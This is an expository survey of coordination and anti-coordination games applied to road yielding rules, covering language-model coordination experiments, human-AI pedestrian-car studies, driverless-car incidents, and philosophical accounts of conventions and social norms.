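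Yann Bramoullé showed in *Anti-coordination and social interactions* (2007) that the shape of a network affects equilibria much more in anti-coordination games than in coordination games. In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus* (2010), Stephen Judd, Michael Kearns and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik studied people who tried either to agree on a colour with their neighbours or to differ from them. Adding more long-distance connections made agreeing easier and differing harder, probably because such connections help a common choice spread but also link parts of the network that have settled on incompatible patterns.

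The evidence on how local contact affects matching is mixed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that agents who met only their four nearest neighbours formed a norm faster than agents who met others further away, because they met the same partners more often. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite work by Kittock and by Delgado in which populations took longer to agree when their networks had longer paths between members. Frequent contact speeds up agreement among neighbours, but long paths slow its spread to everyone else. Which effect is stronger may depend on the learning rule.

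### Language models on a ring

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could escape the endless switching. 3, 5 or 11 copies of a model were arranged in a ring, and each chose between two colours. With an odd number of copies, at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour, so the aim was to reach an arrangement with only one such pair and keep it. All the copies started with the same colour and chose simultaneously for 15 rounds. They could not talk to each other, but each saw its neighbours' past colours and could write private notes for its next turn.

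The proximity score in the table is 0 if the average number of clashes equals the starting number, and 100 if clashes are at their minimum in every round. Stability is the percentage of rounds in which clashes did not increase.

| Agents | Proximity, ring of 3 | Proximity, ring of 11 | Stability, ring of 3 | Stability, ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5 | 69.9 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2 | 2.5 | 98.7 | 89.0 |
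| Random choice | 68.8 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 66.7 |
| Reconsidering with probability 0.3 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 93.0 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better than the small GPT-4.1 nano because it stopped changing colours once it had reached a good arrangement. But on the ring of three it barely beat random choice, because choosing at random there produces only one clash three times in four. A simple program in which each agent reconsidered its colour only some of the time came closer than o3 to the minimum number of clashes on every ring.

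The notes o3 wrote show how it broke the loop. It began by choosing whichever colour its neighbours were not using, but when all the copies kept switching together, it started waiting a round before changing. In one case, three of the five copies on a ring waited while the other two switched, which left a single clash. The smaller o3-mini had always failed on the ring of three, but it succeeded in two of three trials when the researchers gave it o3's notes.

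In a brief additional test, GPT-5.1 found a more dependable solution. The prompt numbered the copies, and the model proposed that the lowest-numbered copy switch while the others stayed. On a ring of three, this removes all but one clash in a single step. The numbers create a role asymmetry, like the one between two drivers at a crossroads, so the solution doesn't depend on luck. These models were early and the tests were small, so the order in which the models found such solutions matters less than the solutions.

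### Agents that did not learn together

Populations that learn separately may settle on different norms. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) trained ten agents to travel around a grid and repeated the training 20 times. In some runs the agents learned to keep left, and in others to keep right. An agent that kept left would collide with agents that kept right. Adding 20 observations of an existing group to the training, two for each agent, was enough for new agents to adopt a compatible convention.

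Self-play can therefore produce skilled drivers that are poor partners for people. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as one of the main obstacles to using such programs on real roads, and trains its drivers to stay close to a model of human driving. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), agents that learned only from the outcome of encounters between pedestrians and vehicles did worse than agents also rewarded for qualities such as predictability.

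*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested language models with partners that had planned separately. One task, modelled on a video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, is a tunnel five tiles long. Two agents start at opposite ends and have to swap places, but the middle tile has room for only one. Each turn, an agent can move left, move right or stay. If both try to enter the middle tile, neither moves. Every turn reduces the score by one point, so one agent should wait while the other passes.

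In one version, five models each wrote programs for the tunnel. Each program contained instructions for both positions, so the researchers could take the two sets of instructions from the same program (self-play) or from different programs (cross-play). The best programs scored −5 in self-play.

| Where the two sets of instructions came from | Average score | Average score with shared principles |
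|---|---|---|
| The same program | −11.5 | −8.5 |
| Two programs by the same model | −24.2 | −27.6 |
| Programs by two different models | −21.8 | −16.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored a perfect −5 in self-play but −68 when the two sets of instructions came from separate programs it had written, and two thirds of those pairings failed. The programs had information about their positions, which gave them a role asymmetry to use, but one might let the left-hand agent go first and another the right-hand agent. Role labels turn the tunnel into a coordination game over which role has priority, and programs written separately have no shared history to settle it.

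Models that chose each move as they went along rarely failed in the tunnel. Hayler and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 failed in 2 per cent of games and Grok 4.1 Fast in none. The models could react when a move did not work, as pedestrians do. This test differs from meeting another developer's model, and from playing a copy only once, with no second chance.

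### Shared written principles

The shared principles in the table are a short text that all developers could add to their agents' instructions. Agents that follow it would avoid any convention that they could replace with an equivalent one, and any assignment of roles that they could reverse. In the tunnel, this advice rules out the solution, because the agents need either "left goes first" or its opposite, and both rules are arbitrary. The principles made little clear difference to the programs' cross-play, given how much the scores varied.

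The effect is clearer in a second task, where two agents start on the same side of a fragile bridge and must both cross it. The bridge collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row, and a collapse carries a 1,000-point penalty. With the principles, Grok's average score improved from −150 to −16, but its failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent. The agents stopped destroying the bridge but stood waiting for each other to cross.

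The principles worked well where agents had a safe alternative to guessing. In Cat & Dog, one player sees an animal and can turn on a light to tell the other player which animal it is, but the two have not agreed what the light means. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them and show the animal. Without the principles, Grok averaged −0.75 with a copy of itself because it kept using the light. With them, it always removed the wall and scored 5. Four different models also scored 5 in every pairing when they shared the principles, but their scores were erratic without the principles.

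More capable models did not reliably avoid the mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6 to 11 per cent of trials, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 never removed it with low reasoning effort, but removed it in 74 per cent of trials with high effort.

The same caution lowers scores when agents have time to establish a convention. In a ten-round version of the signalling game, Grok averaged 96 points without the principles and GPT-5.2 averaged 83, because the players could learn what a signal meant and then use it. With the principles, both models chose the safe option in every round and scored 50.

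Hayler and colleagues prefer this excessive caution to conventions that fail badly. At the crossroads, the payoffs support this preference in a single meeting, since two drivers who wait get 0 and two who go get −10. But if both drivers keep waiting, neither gets across, and an instruction to avoid arbitrary rules gives them no way to decide who should move.

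## Yielding rules on real roads

Drivers who have never met and cannot talk get through junctions because traffic codes have already settled who moves. Most of the rules in these codes fit one of the two games:

| Rule | Kind of game | What tells the road users apart |
|---|---|---|
| Driving side | Coordination | Nothing needed |
| Meaning of signals | Coordination | Nothing needed |
| Priority to the right | Anti-coordination | Which driver has the other on the right |
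| Main road first | Anti-coordination | Which road each driver is on |
| All-way stop | Anti-coordination | Who arrived first, then position |
| Narrow bridge | Anti-coordination | Direction of travel |
| Roundabout | Anti-coordination | Who is already in the circle |
| Alternate merging | Anti-coordination | Whose lane went last |
| Pedestrian crossing | Anti-coordination | Who is on foot |

The international treaty on these rules, the 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic*, leaves the choice of driving side to national law. It defines the "direction of traffic" as the right-hand side where national law requires drivers to let oncoming vehicles pass on their left, and as the left-hand side elsewhere. A country must use the same side on all its roads, with a small exception for transit roads.

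A traffic light involves both games. Two drivers who meet at an intersection need to anti-coordinate, with one going while the other waits. The light can assign those roles only after everyone has coordinated by learning that red means stop.

### The wording of the yielding rules

In the crossroads game a driver either goes or yields, but the Convention's definition of giving way allows a driver to keep moving as long as this does not force others to "change the direction or speed of their vehicles abruptly". A driver who slows a little and slips in behind the other car has therefore given way.

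Where traffic keeps to the right, the Convention gives priority by default to vehicles from the right at junctions without signs. Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, give priority to the car coming from the right even if the other car arrived slightly earlier. California's Vehicle Code gives priority to a car that has already entered the junction, and position matters only when two cars enter together. This difference may be one reason Americans struggle with the German rule. In the U.S. Army's *Stay safe driving*, a driving tester in Wiesbaden calls not knowing the rule "the biggest weakness that we see".

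Geometry gives the rule some support in countries that drive on the right. Suppose a northbound car and a westbound car enter a junction together at the same speed. Their paths cross in the north-east corner. The westbound car, which is on the other's right, gets there after crossing a quarter of the junction, while the northbound car has to cross three quarters. The rule therefore gives priority to the car that would reach the crossing point first anyway. In countries that drive on the left, the distances are reversed, and the Convention lets those countries choose their own rule. Geometry alone doesn't determine their choice, since Australia drives on the left and still gives priority to the right.

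Several rules apply where a road is too narrow for two cars. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration tells drivers to give way if the obstacle, such as snow or parked cars, is on their side. A narrow bridge obstructs both drivers equally, so many countries put up signs that give one direction priority. On a steep, narrow road in California, the driver going downhill must yield and, if necessary, back up. The slope also affects the payoffs, because stopping is usually more trouble for the driver who is climbing.

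The German code also settles an ambiguity in "first come, first served". The first driver to reach a parking space has priority, and keeps that priority while driving past the space to reverse in. Without that clause, a driver close behind could claim to have been the first to turn in.

Merging rules can assign fixed roles or have drivers take turns. In Norway, a driver whose lane ends must give way to cars in the next lane. If two lanes become one, with neither marked as ending, drivers merge one at a time from each side, like the teeth of a zip. German law requires this alternation even when only one lane ends. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020), a survey of how driverless cars could work together, treats merging as mainly cooperative because everyone wants to avoid a crash. Merging becomes a competition for space only in very dense traffic, where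 the zip rule is most useful.

At a pedestrian crossing without lights, the Convention requires drivers to let people cross once they have stepped or are stepping onto it. Priority therefore depends on moving first as well as on being on foot. Britain's *Highway Code* goes further and advises drivers to give way to people still waiting at the kerb.

### Four cars at once

Priority to the right applies to two cars at a time. Suppose four cars reach an unmarked crossroads together, one from each direction, and all want to go straight on. The northbound driver must wait for the westbound car, the westbound driver for the southbound car, the southbound driver for the eastbound car, and the eastbound driver for the northbound car, so none of them may go.

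The deadlock disappears if any one car is missing. Without the eastbound car, for example, the southbound driver has nobody on the right and goes first, followed by the westbound and then the northbound driver. The deadlock is rare on quiet roads. If each approach has a car waiting a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all four are occupied one time in 10,000. If each has a car waiting half the time, this happens one time in 16, and the junction probably needs signs or lights.

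Mariani and colleagues distinguish two properties that any system for managing a junction should have. Safety means that cars never collide, and liveness means that every car eventually gets across. With four cars, priority to the right is safe if everyone obeys it, but it lacks liveness.

The German code offers a way out of the deadlock by requiring drivers with priority to give it up when the traffic situation requires. Others may rely on this only after they have reached an understanding with the driver who gives way. Suppose the northbound driver waves the eastbound car through. The southbound driver can then go, followed by the westbound driver and finally the northbound driver. Everyone wants somebody to wave, but whoever does so goes last. The rule therefore replaces one anti-coordination problem with another, in which one of the four drivers has to volunteer.

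If four drivers met at a junction, couldn't signal, and each set off at random with the same probability, the chance that exactly one would move would be highest, at 42 per cent, when that probability was one quarter. Two or more would then set off at once 26 per cent of the time.

### When two drivers are both first

A first-come rule puts any number of cars in order, provided they arrive at different times. At an all-way stop, each driver halts before entering, which makes the order of arrival easier to see. But suppose nobody can tell who was first when two drivers arrive within half a second of each other. If each driver is equally likely to arrive at any moment in a ten-second period, about one pair in ten will seem to tie.

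When cars tie, California gives priority to the one on the right. This settles a tie between two cars on crossing roads, but if four cars tie, each has another on its right, so every driver has to yield. Under the same assumptions, four drivers would all arrive within half a second of one another only about once in 2,000 times. Using order of arrival first, and position only to break ties, therefore avoids most of the weaknesses of each rule. Drivers still need to agree that a tie has occurred. If one driver thinks she was clearly first and the driver on her right thinks they tied, both will go.

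### Why roundabouts changed their rule

In countries that drive on the right, traffic circulates anticlockwise around a roundabout, so entering cars come from the right of the cars already in the circle. The ordinary rule of priority to the right therefore favours entering cars. In countries that drive on the left, the same rule favours circulating cars.

The difference matters a great deal in heavy traffic. If entering cars have priority, circulating cars must stop to let them in. New arrivals fill each space that opens, so the circle stays full. Cars that need to travel further round cannot reach their exits, and they block the cars behind them. If circulating cars have priority, they never have to wait for entering cars, and the circle can empty as long as the exits are clear.

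According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Roundabouts: An Informational Guide* (2000), early American traffic circles gave priority to entering vehicles, and fell out of favour after the mid-1950s because of congestion and crashes. Britain made entering drivers give way in 1966, which, according to the guide, kept circles from locking up. France made the same change in the 1980s, although the circle round the Arc de Triomphe still gives priority to entering cars. There is a strong case that the new rule prevents blocking, because this follows from how the circle fills. How much it reduced crashes is less certain, because engineers were also making roundabouts smaller and entries slower.

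Giving priority to circulating cars also has a weakness, because a steady stream of them can shut out cars at one entrance. Suppose circulating cars pass at random and an entering driver needs a gap of four seconds. If a car passes every six seconds on average, about half the gaps are long enough. If one passes every two seconds, only 14 per cent are, and a driver has to check about seven gaps on average to find one. The queue in the first case is a nuisance and the queue in the second may call for traffic lights, but neither blocks the whole junction.

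### When drivers ignore the rule

Drivers may coordinate on a yielding rule that differs from the legal one. In Sweden, Helmers and Åberg (1978) studied junctions where priority to the right applied but one road looked more important. At a T-junction, the legal rule can give priority to a car joining from the side road, but drivers on the through road tended to behave as if they had priority. Janssen and colleagues (1988) likewise found that drivers in the Netherlands followed the road layout over the formal rule.

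The two conventions work badly together. Suppose a car comes from a side road on the right, and a share *s* of drivers follow the layout while the rest follow the law. The driver on the through road then goes with probability *s*, and the driver on the side road with probability 1 − *s*. As when drivers misjudge their roles, the average payoff is 2.5 − 15*s*(1 − *s*). It is only 0.1 when 80 per cent of drivers follow the layout.

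Going is the better choice only if the other driver's chance of going is below one in five. A cautious driver on the side road should therefore yield unless *s* is below 20 per cent, and one on the through road should yield unless *s* is above 80 per cent. Between these values, both would do best to wait, even though the law gives one of them priority.

When drivers' convention conflicts with the law, legislators can change the law to match it. Australian law makes an exception to the priority-to-the-right rule at T-junctions, where drivers on the road that ends must give way. New Zealand introduced a similar rule across the whole country at once, at 5 a.m. on 25 March 2012, as Sweden did when it changed its driving side.

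*The Zebra Crossing Game* (Bjørnskau, 2017) describes another gap between law and practice. In Norway, cyclists who ride over a pedestrian crossing must yield to cars, but drivers usually yield to them. The law helps to explain why. A cyclist who gets off and pushes the bicycle counts as a pedestrian and has priority, but takes longer to cross. A driver who will probably have to wait anyway loses less time by letting the cyclist ride. Drivers also risk far less injury in a collision than cyclists do, which on its own would favour cyclists yielding, so the risk of injury alone doesn't determine who yields.

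### What the payoff table leaves out

In the crossroads game, both drivers choose once, at the same moment. Real drivers watch each other for several seconds and can change their minds until they are too close to stop. If one driver is visibly past that point, the other gets 2 for yielding and −10 for going. The only sensible outcome is then for the other driver to yield, which gives the driver who committed first 3.

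Speed makes commitment easier. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 13 metres from 30 km/h. The faster car is committed from further away, so a driver who wants to go first has a reason to speed up. If both drivers do this, neither can stop in time. Traffic codes are meant to remove this incentive. The Convention requires drivers to approach junctions slowly enough to stop for vehicles with priority, and the German code requires drivers who must yield to show early, by approaching at a moderate speed, that they will wait.

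The German requirement also helps the driver with priority. If the other car slows down early, she can go without guessing. A driver who brakes at the last moment has technically yielded but may have frightened her into stopping, and both can then lose several seconds.

Eye contact can help by showing both people that they have seen each other. Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015) found in *A pedestrian's stare and drivers' stopping behavior* that drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who looked at them. Looking away can also be an advantage. A pedestrian who steps out while staring at a phone cannot respond to a driver's threat to keep going, so the driver has to stop. This is dangerous because it fails if the driver is also looking at a phone.

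### Pedestrians and cars in the laboratory

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* describes an experiment from July 2026 in which 96 people took part in 3,456 encounters. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car on crossing paths. They could accelerate, brake or hold their speed, and the average encounter lasted about six seconds. Players did not know whom they were facing, and sometimes they faced a program instead of a person.

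Each player started an encounter with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed. The first to cross gained 50. After a collision, the car's player got −100 and the pedestrian's got −150. A player who accelerated for one second and crossed first would therefore get 83, and a partner who held a steady speed and crossed second would get 50. As at the crossroads, going first was best, yielding smoothly was nearly as good, and a collision was by far the worst.

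The starting positions and speeds could favour the car, the pedestrian or neither. When they favoured neither, both players would reach the crossing point after ten seconds at their initial speeds, so at least one had to change speed to avoid a collision. The player with the better starting position or speed tended to go first, and position mattered somewhat more than speed. When neither had an advantage, the car was more likely to go first, presumably because its player had less to lose from a collision. Players thus settled who went first using both the starting conditions, which changed from trial to trial, and which of them was the car.

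By comparing good encounters with bad ones, the researchers identified three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** It should become clear early who will go first. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the chances that the pedestrian would go first, that the car would, or that they would collide. They measured uncertainty as −Σ*p* log₂ *p*, which is 0 if one outcome is certain and 1.58 if all three are equally likely. In the best encounters it fell quickly, and before collisions it stayed high until late.
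- **Value alignment.** One player should push ahead while the other holds back. The researchers gave each player an angle from 0° for selfish to 90° for altruistic, and found that the two angles added up to about 90° when an encounter went well.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player with the better position, the higher speed or the smaller collision penalty should usually go first.

Value alignment is the least convincing of these as a measure of what people value, because the researchers calculated the angles entirely from distances and speeds. Two players who both keep to average speed get about 45° each, so their angles add up to about 90° even if they are about to collide.

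The payment scheme may also have affected how people played, because participants earned money according to how their total score ranked against others'. A player who yielded therefore kept 50 points but helped a rival, which makes the game more like chicken than the points alone would.

The researchers then tested five small, fast language models. At each of 6,924 moments in the recorded encounters, they let a model control one of the two players for two seconds. The other player followed the recorded path and could not react. The neural network estimated the probability of a collision and the probability that the model would go first. The table compares each model with the people it replaced.

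| Model | With only a description of the task | With the three principles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick | Higher collision risk, no more likely to go first | Lower collision risk, equally likely to go first |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Higher collision risk, more likely to go first | Similar collision risk, more likely to go first |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Lower collision risk, less likely to go first | Lower collision risk, still somewhat less likely to go first |

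Telling the models to work out the other player's intentions first did not reliably help. Telling them to fear collisions made them safer but too hesitant. Besides general advice, the prompt with the principles supplied running measurements of uncertainty and of the two angles. It also told the model to accelerate decisively if it had a clear advantage and hold its speed otherwise, so the models were following a fairly specific convention.

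Language models are too slow to play such a game live, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt. Another 24 people then played against these networks. The paper mostly reports the results as percentage differences, which imply roughly these average scores:

| Person's partner | Partner's score | Person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with only the task description | 21 | 10 | 31 |
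| Network told to infer intentions | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Another person | 41 | 41 | 83 |
| Network told to fear collisions | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Network with the three principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |

The network with the principles did best, with a total 43 per cent higher than that of two people. But the much simpler instruction to fear collisions produced most of the same improvement over the basic network. In both cases the person gained more than the network, which suggests that the networks often let people go first. If many cars behaved this way, pedestrians would benefit, but passengers might have slower journeys.

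Advantage awareness made little difference when a network played against recorded people, because people already adjust to whoever has the advantage. But it was essential when a network played a copy of itself. Without it, the two copies had no agreed way to use the roles their positions gave them.

### Driverless cars at junctions

Early driverless cars had trouble with the informal rules of all-way stops. In 2015 the *New York Times* described a Google test car that had become stuck at an all-way stop in 2009. It waited for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward and taking its turn. Google later programmed its cars to edge forward to show that they meant to go. The formal rule set the order, but drivers also expected each other to claim their turns.

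Driver-assistance software can also fail to stop when it should. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software could let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when it detected nobody nearby. There is no game if no other road user is present, but the software may have missed someone, and a full stop gives both sides time to notice each other.

In December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At a dark light, California law requires drivers to stop and proceed when it is safe, and if two enter together, the one on the right has priority. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of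 the power cut. They sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited while traffic built up around them.

Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that the cars stopped in place or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and cites local accounts of blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening. In Mariani and colleagues' terms, this was mainly a failure of liveness. A four-way stop works only if each car takes its turn, and other drivers cannot easily tell whether a motionless car is giving way, waiting for an answer or broken. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

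In other failures, cars stopped correctly but moved off too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated its software, but most of the violations that later led the regulator to open a new inquiry happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

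In a July 2026 letter to all developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that these were rare cases. Nearly every traffic code makes other drivers yield to an emergency vehicle, whatever the usual priority, so a car that misses the flashing lights will keep following the usual priority rules when they no longer apply.

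In November 2026, Waymo recalled cars that could stop for an officer's hand signal at a junction and then fail to stay stopped. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Claims Journal describes a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall. A second recall, for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month.

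An officer's gesture assigns roles as a traffic light does, but it is harder to follow. A driver who looks away from a red light can check it again, whereas a raised hand may last only a second, and the instruction still applies after the hand has dropped or a lorry has blocked the view. The car therefore has to remember the signal and wait for another one, instead of returning to the ordinary rules when it can no longer see the gesture. The other drivers have seen the officer too, and will assume that the car is still waiting.

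Officers also contradict the other signals. The Vienna Convention puts an authorized official's instructions above traffic lights, and lights above priority signs. This prevents one driver from obeying the officer while another obeys the light, but it works only if drivers recognize who is authorized. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Most human drivers would look at the person's clothes, the state of the junction and what everyone else was doing.

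These cases do not show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Rivers cites Waymo's figure that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the company reported no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane incidents. But crash figures leave out other kinds of failure, such as a car blocking a junction for ten minutes.

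## When a convention becomes an obligation

A driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right acts against his own interest, and that is enough to make keeping right an equilibrium. Other drivers would also blame him, and he would probably admit that they had reason to. Philosophers disagree about whether such blame is part of what makes a rule a social norm or only tends to accompany one.

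### Bicchieri's conditions

*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), sorts rules by the conditions under which people are willing to follow them. People in Pittsburgh would wear coats in winter whatever their neighbours wore, so wearing a coat is only a shared habit. Moral rules also hold whatever others do, at least in principle. With conventions and social norms, people prefer to follow the rule only if they expect enough others to follow it. Bicchieri calls this a conditional preference, and the belief it depends on an empirical expectation.

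That belief is enough for a convention, but a social norm also needs a normative expectation, the belief that enough other people think one ought to follow the rule. Some people comply once they hold both beliefs, because they accept others' expectations as legitimate. Others comply only if they also think someone might punish or reward them.

Drivers say that people ought to keep right, but Bicchieri reads this as prudent advice to anyone who wants to stay alive. "Ought" has a stronger sense when we say that someone dividing a cake ought to cut equal slices, because fairness is a duty. Normative expectations concern duties of this kind.

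On Bicchieri's account, a convention exists only while people follow it, but a social norm can exist even if nobody follows it. Her example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them in debt, and they hunted alone so that they would not have to share. They would not have needed to avoid situations in which a norm of reciprocity applied if they no longer felt bound by it.

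### How a social norm changes the game

Bicchieri holds that conventions solve coordination games, while social norms apply to mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict. In her version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so defecting is each player's dominant strategy.

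Suppose a norm of cooperation exists, and someone who follows it would dislike cheating a partner who cooperates. Bicchieri assumes this person would rank that outcome below mutual defection. Cooperating then becomes the best reply to cooperation, while defecting is still the best reply to defection, so the norm has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

How much trust this requires depends on how strongly people feel about the norm. Suppose guilt or disapproval lowers a player's payoff from cheating a cooperator by *g*, from 4 to 4 − *g*. The game becomes a coordination game once *g* exceeds 1, and the mixed-equilibrium formula then gives a tipping point of 1/*g*. A player for whom *g* is 2 should cooperate if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. If *g* is 3.5, which produces Bicchieri's ranking, a 29 per cent chance of cooperation is enough.

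This would explain why, in experiments with repeated games of this type, many people often cooperate at first, but cooperation drops sharply once some players defect. The others may still approve of cooperating and have only stopped expecting it from other players.

Chicken also mixes conflict with common interest, but a norm can change it differently. With the payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1, suppose a norm requires both drivers to swerve. If guilt lowers the payoff from going straight against a driver who swerves by more than 1, swerving becomes the best reply to swerving. It was already the best reply to going straight, so it is now dominant. Drivers who feel this guilt will swerve whatever they expect others to do, and the game is no longer one of coordination or anti-coordination.

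### Do norms and conventions differ in kind?

Margaret Gilbert's deeper objection to Lewis concerns what people owe one another. In *On Social Facts* (1989), she argues that a convention is a rule that the members of a group jointly accept as their own, and that this joint acceptance entitles each of them to rebuke a member who breaks it. Lewis's conditions, which describe individuals' preferences and expectations, explain why it is foolish to break a convention but not why anyone else is entitled to complain.

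Lewis gave a partial answer: people should presumably do what suits both themselves and others, and his fourth condition implies that following a convention does so. On this account, the obligation comes from a general principle about other people's preferences, whereas Gilbert wants it to come from the convention itself. Guala (2013), in *The normativity of Lewis conventions*, accepts that Lewis's conventions are not normative in themselves, but doubts that Lewis was merely analysing the everyday concept. Guala therefore judges the theory by empirical evidence, and concludes that it misses an important aspect of real conventions.

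Nicholas Southwood and Lina Eriksson think it is a mistake to treat obligation as part of a convention. In *Norms and Conventions* (2011), they argue that conventions depend on what people do and want, while norms depend on neither. Conventions mainly help people coordinate, and norms mainly make people accountable to one another. They later developed a definition of norms with Geoffrey Brennan and Robert Goodin. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know that this many members do.

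This definition does not include behaviour, so a norm and a convention can conflict. The Swedish drivers who illegally took priority on the through road had a convention of following the road layout. If most of them also thought drivers ought to obey the law, and knew that others thought so, their norm conflicted with their convention.

But a rule can be both a convention and a norm. Drivers keep right because others do, and they blame anyone who doesn't, so keeping right is a convention supported by a norm. Brennan and colleagues' definition allows this because it does not restrict norms to any type of game. Bicchieri's definition seems to rule it out, since it applies only to mixed-motive games. Yet she writes that traffic rules can become full social norms, because a reckless driver injures other people. She contrasts this with a trader on a stock exchange floor who uses the wrong hand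 signals and is the only one who loses.

Her two statements are compatible if following a coordination rule is sometimes against a person's interest. At the crossroads, a driver who should yield can gain 1 by speeding up until he can no longer stop, if this forces the other driver to brake. The convention alone would not stop him from doing this, but disapproval would if it lowered his payoff by more than 1. Social norms of coordination can therefore exist, and they matter most when someone could gain by breaking them.

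The stag hunt is Bicchieri's other example of a convention that may need this support. Suppose each hunter gets 2 from a stag and 1 from a hare, and the stag escapes if anyone leaves to chase a hare. If each hunter stays 95 per cent of the time, hunting stag is the better choice in a party of 14 but not in a party of 15, because the chance that all the others stay falls below one half. Hunters in a large party therefore have a reason to punish anyone who leaves, even though nobody gains by leaving when all the others stay.

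### Why some conventions acquire moral force

Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, proposes that a rule is likely to acquire moral force if nearly everyone in the community follows it and anyone who follows it is better off if the people they deal with follow it too. With every convention, following the rule is also in one's own interest if others do, but this is not one of Sugden's two conditions for moral force.

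The second condition closely resembles Lewis's test. Sugden leaves that test out of his definition of a convention but uses the idea to explain why people come to think a convention is right. Grimalda (2001), in *Survey on the Nature, Reasons for Compliance and Emergence of Social Norms*, considers this explanation closer to a psychology of morals than to a theory of how people should behave.

A person who follows a rule and loses because someone else broke it has an obvious reason for resentment, but it is less clear why the rule-breaker should care. In other work Sugden assumes that people have a natural aversion to acting against others' preferences and expectations. Bicchieri replies that this may be true among family and friends, but the aversion is weak among strangers, who need norms most. In her view, strangers comply without the threat of sanctions only if they find the expectations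 reasonable.

Sugden's second condition may also be too narrow. In the thirteenth century, nobody minded if a peasant slurped from a spoon or gnawed a bone and put it back in the common dish. A nobleman who did the same met with contempt, because table manners had come to distinguish the aristocracy. Other nobles had an interest in his manners only after the rule acquired this social meaning. His breach harmed them because of what it signified, and one could not have predicted that harm from the payoffs of the original convention.

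### Who resents a breach

The payoffs predict who will object when someone breaks a driving rule. In the table, we assume that a convention is in force and that one driver breaks it while the other keeps to it. The payoffs in Chicken are 5, 4, 2 and 1.

| Game | Breach | Change for the driver who breaks the rule | Change for the other driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving side | Keeps to the wrong side | −2 | −2 |
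| Crossroads | Goes out of turn | −12 | −13 |
| Crossroads | Yields out of turn | −3 | −2 |
| Chicken | Goes straight out of turn | −1 | −4 |
| Chicken | Swerves out of turn | −1 | +2 |

On a two-way road, a driver on the wrong side harms everyone he meets, so everyone has a reason to resent him. At the crossroads, going out of turn and hesitating both harm the other driver, but going out of turn does much more harm, so it should cause outrage, while hesitating should cause perhaps mild annoyance.

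In chicken, a driver harms the other only by going straight out of turn. A driver who should swerve has nothing to resent if the driver with priority swerves too. Sugden's second condition therefore holds only for the half of the rule that requires swerving. People may come to regard giving way as a duty, but they will regard priority as a right that its holder is free to give up.

Property works in much the same way. *Property as Emergent Order* (Crawford 2022) gives the example of a cinema-goer who drapes her coat over a vacant seat. She has no legal right to the seat, but other people treat it as hers. They might well resent someone who moved the coat, but nobody would resent her for giving the seat away. Crawford models contests over property as hawk-dove games. The payoffs in his tables for these games are ordered differently from those in his intersection game, although he says the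 order is the same. A driver who yields at the intersection gets 3 if the other driver goes and 0 if the other also yields, whereas a dove gets 0 against a hawk and 1 against another dove. This difference makes going first partly a duty at the intersection but purely a right in hawk-dove.

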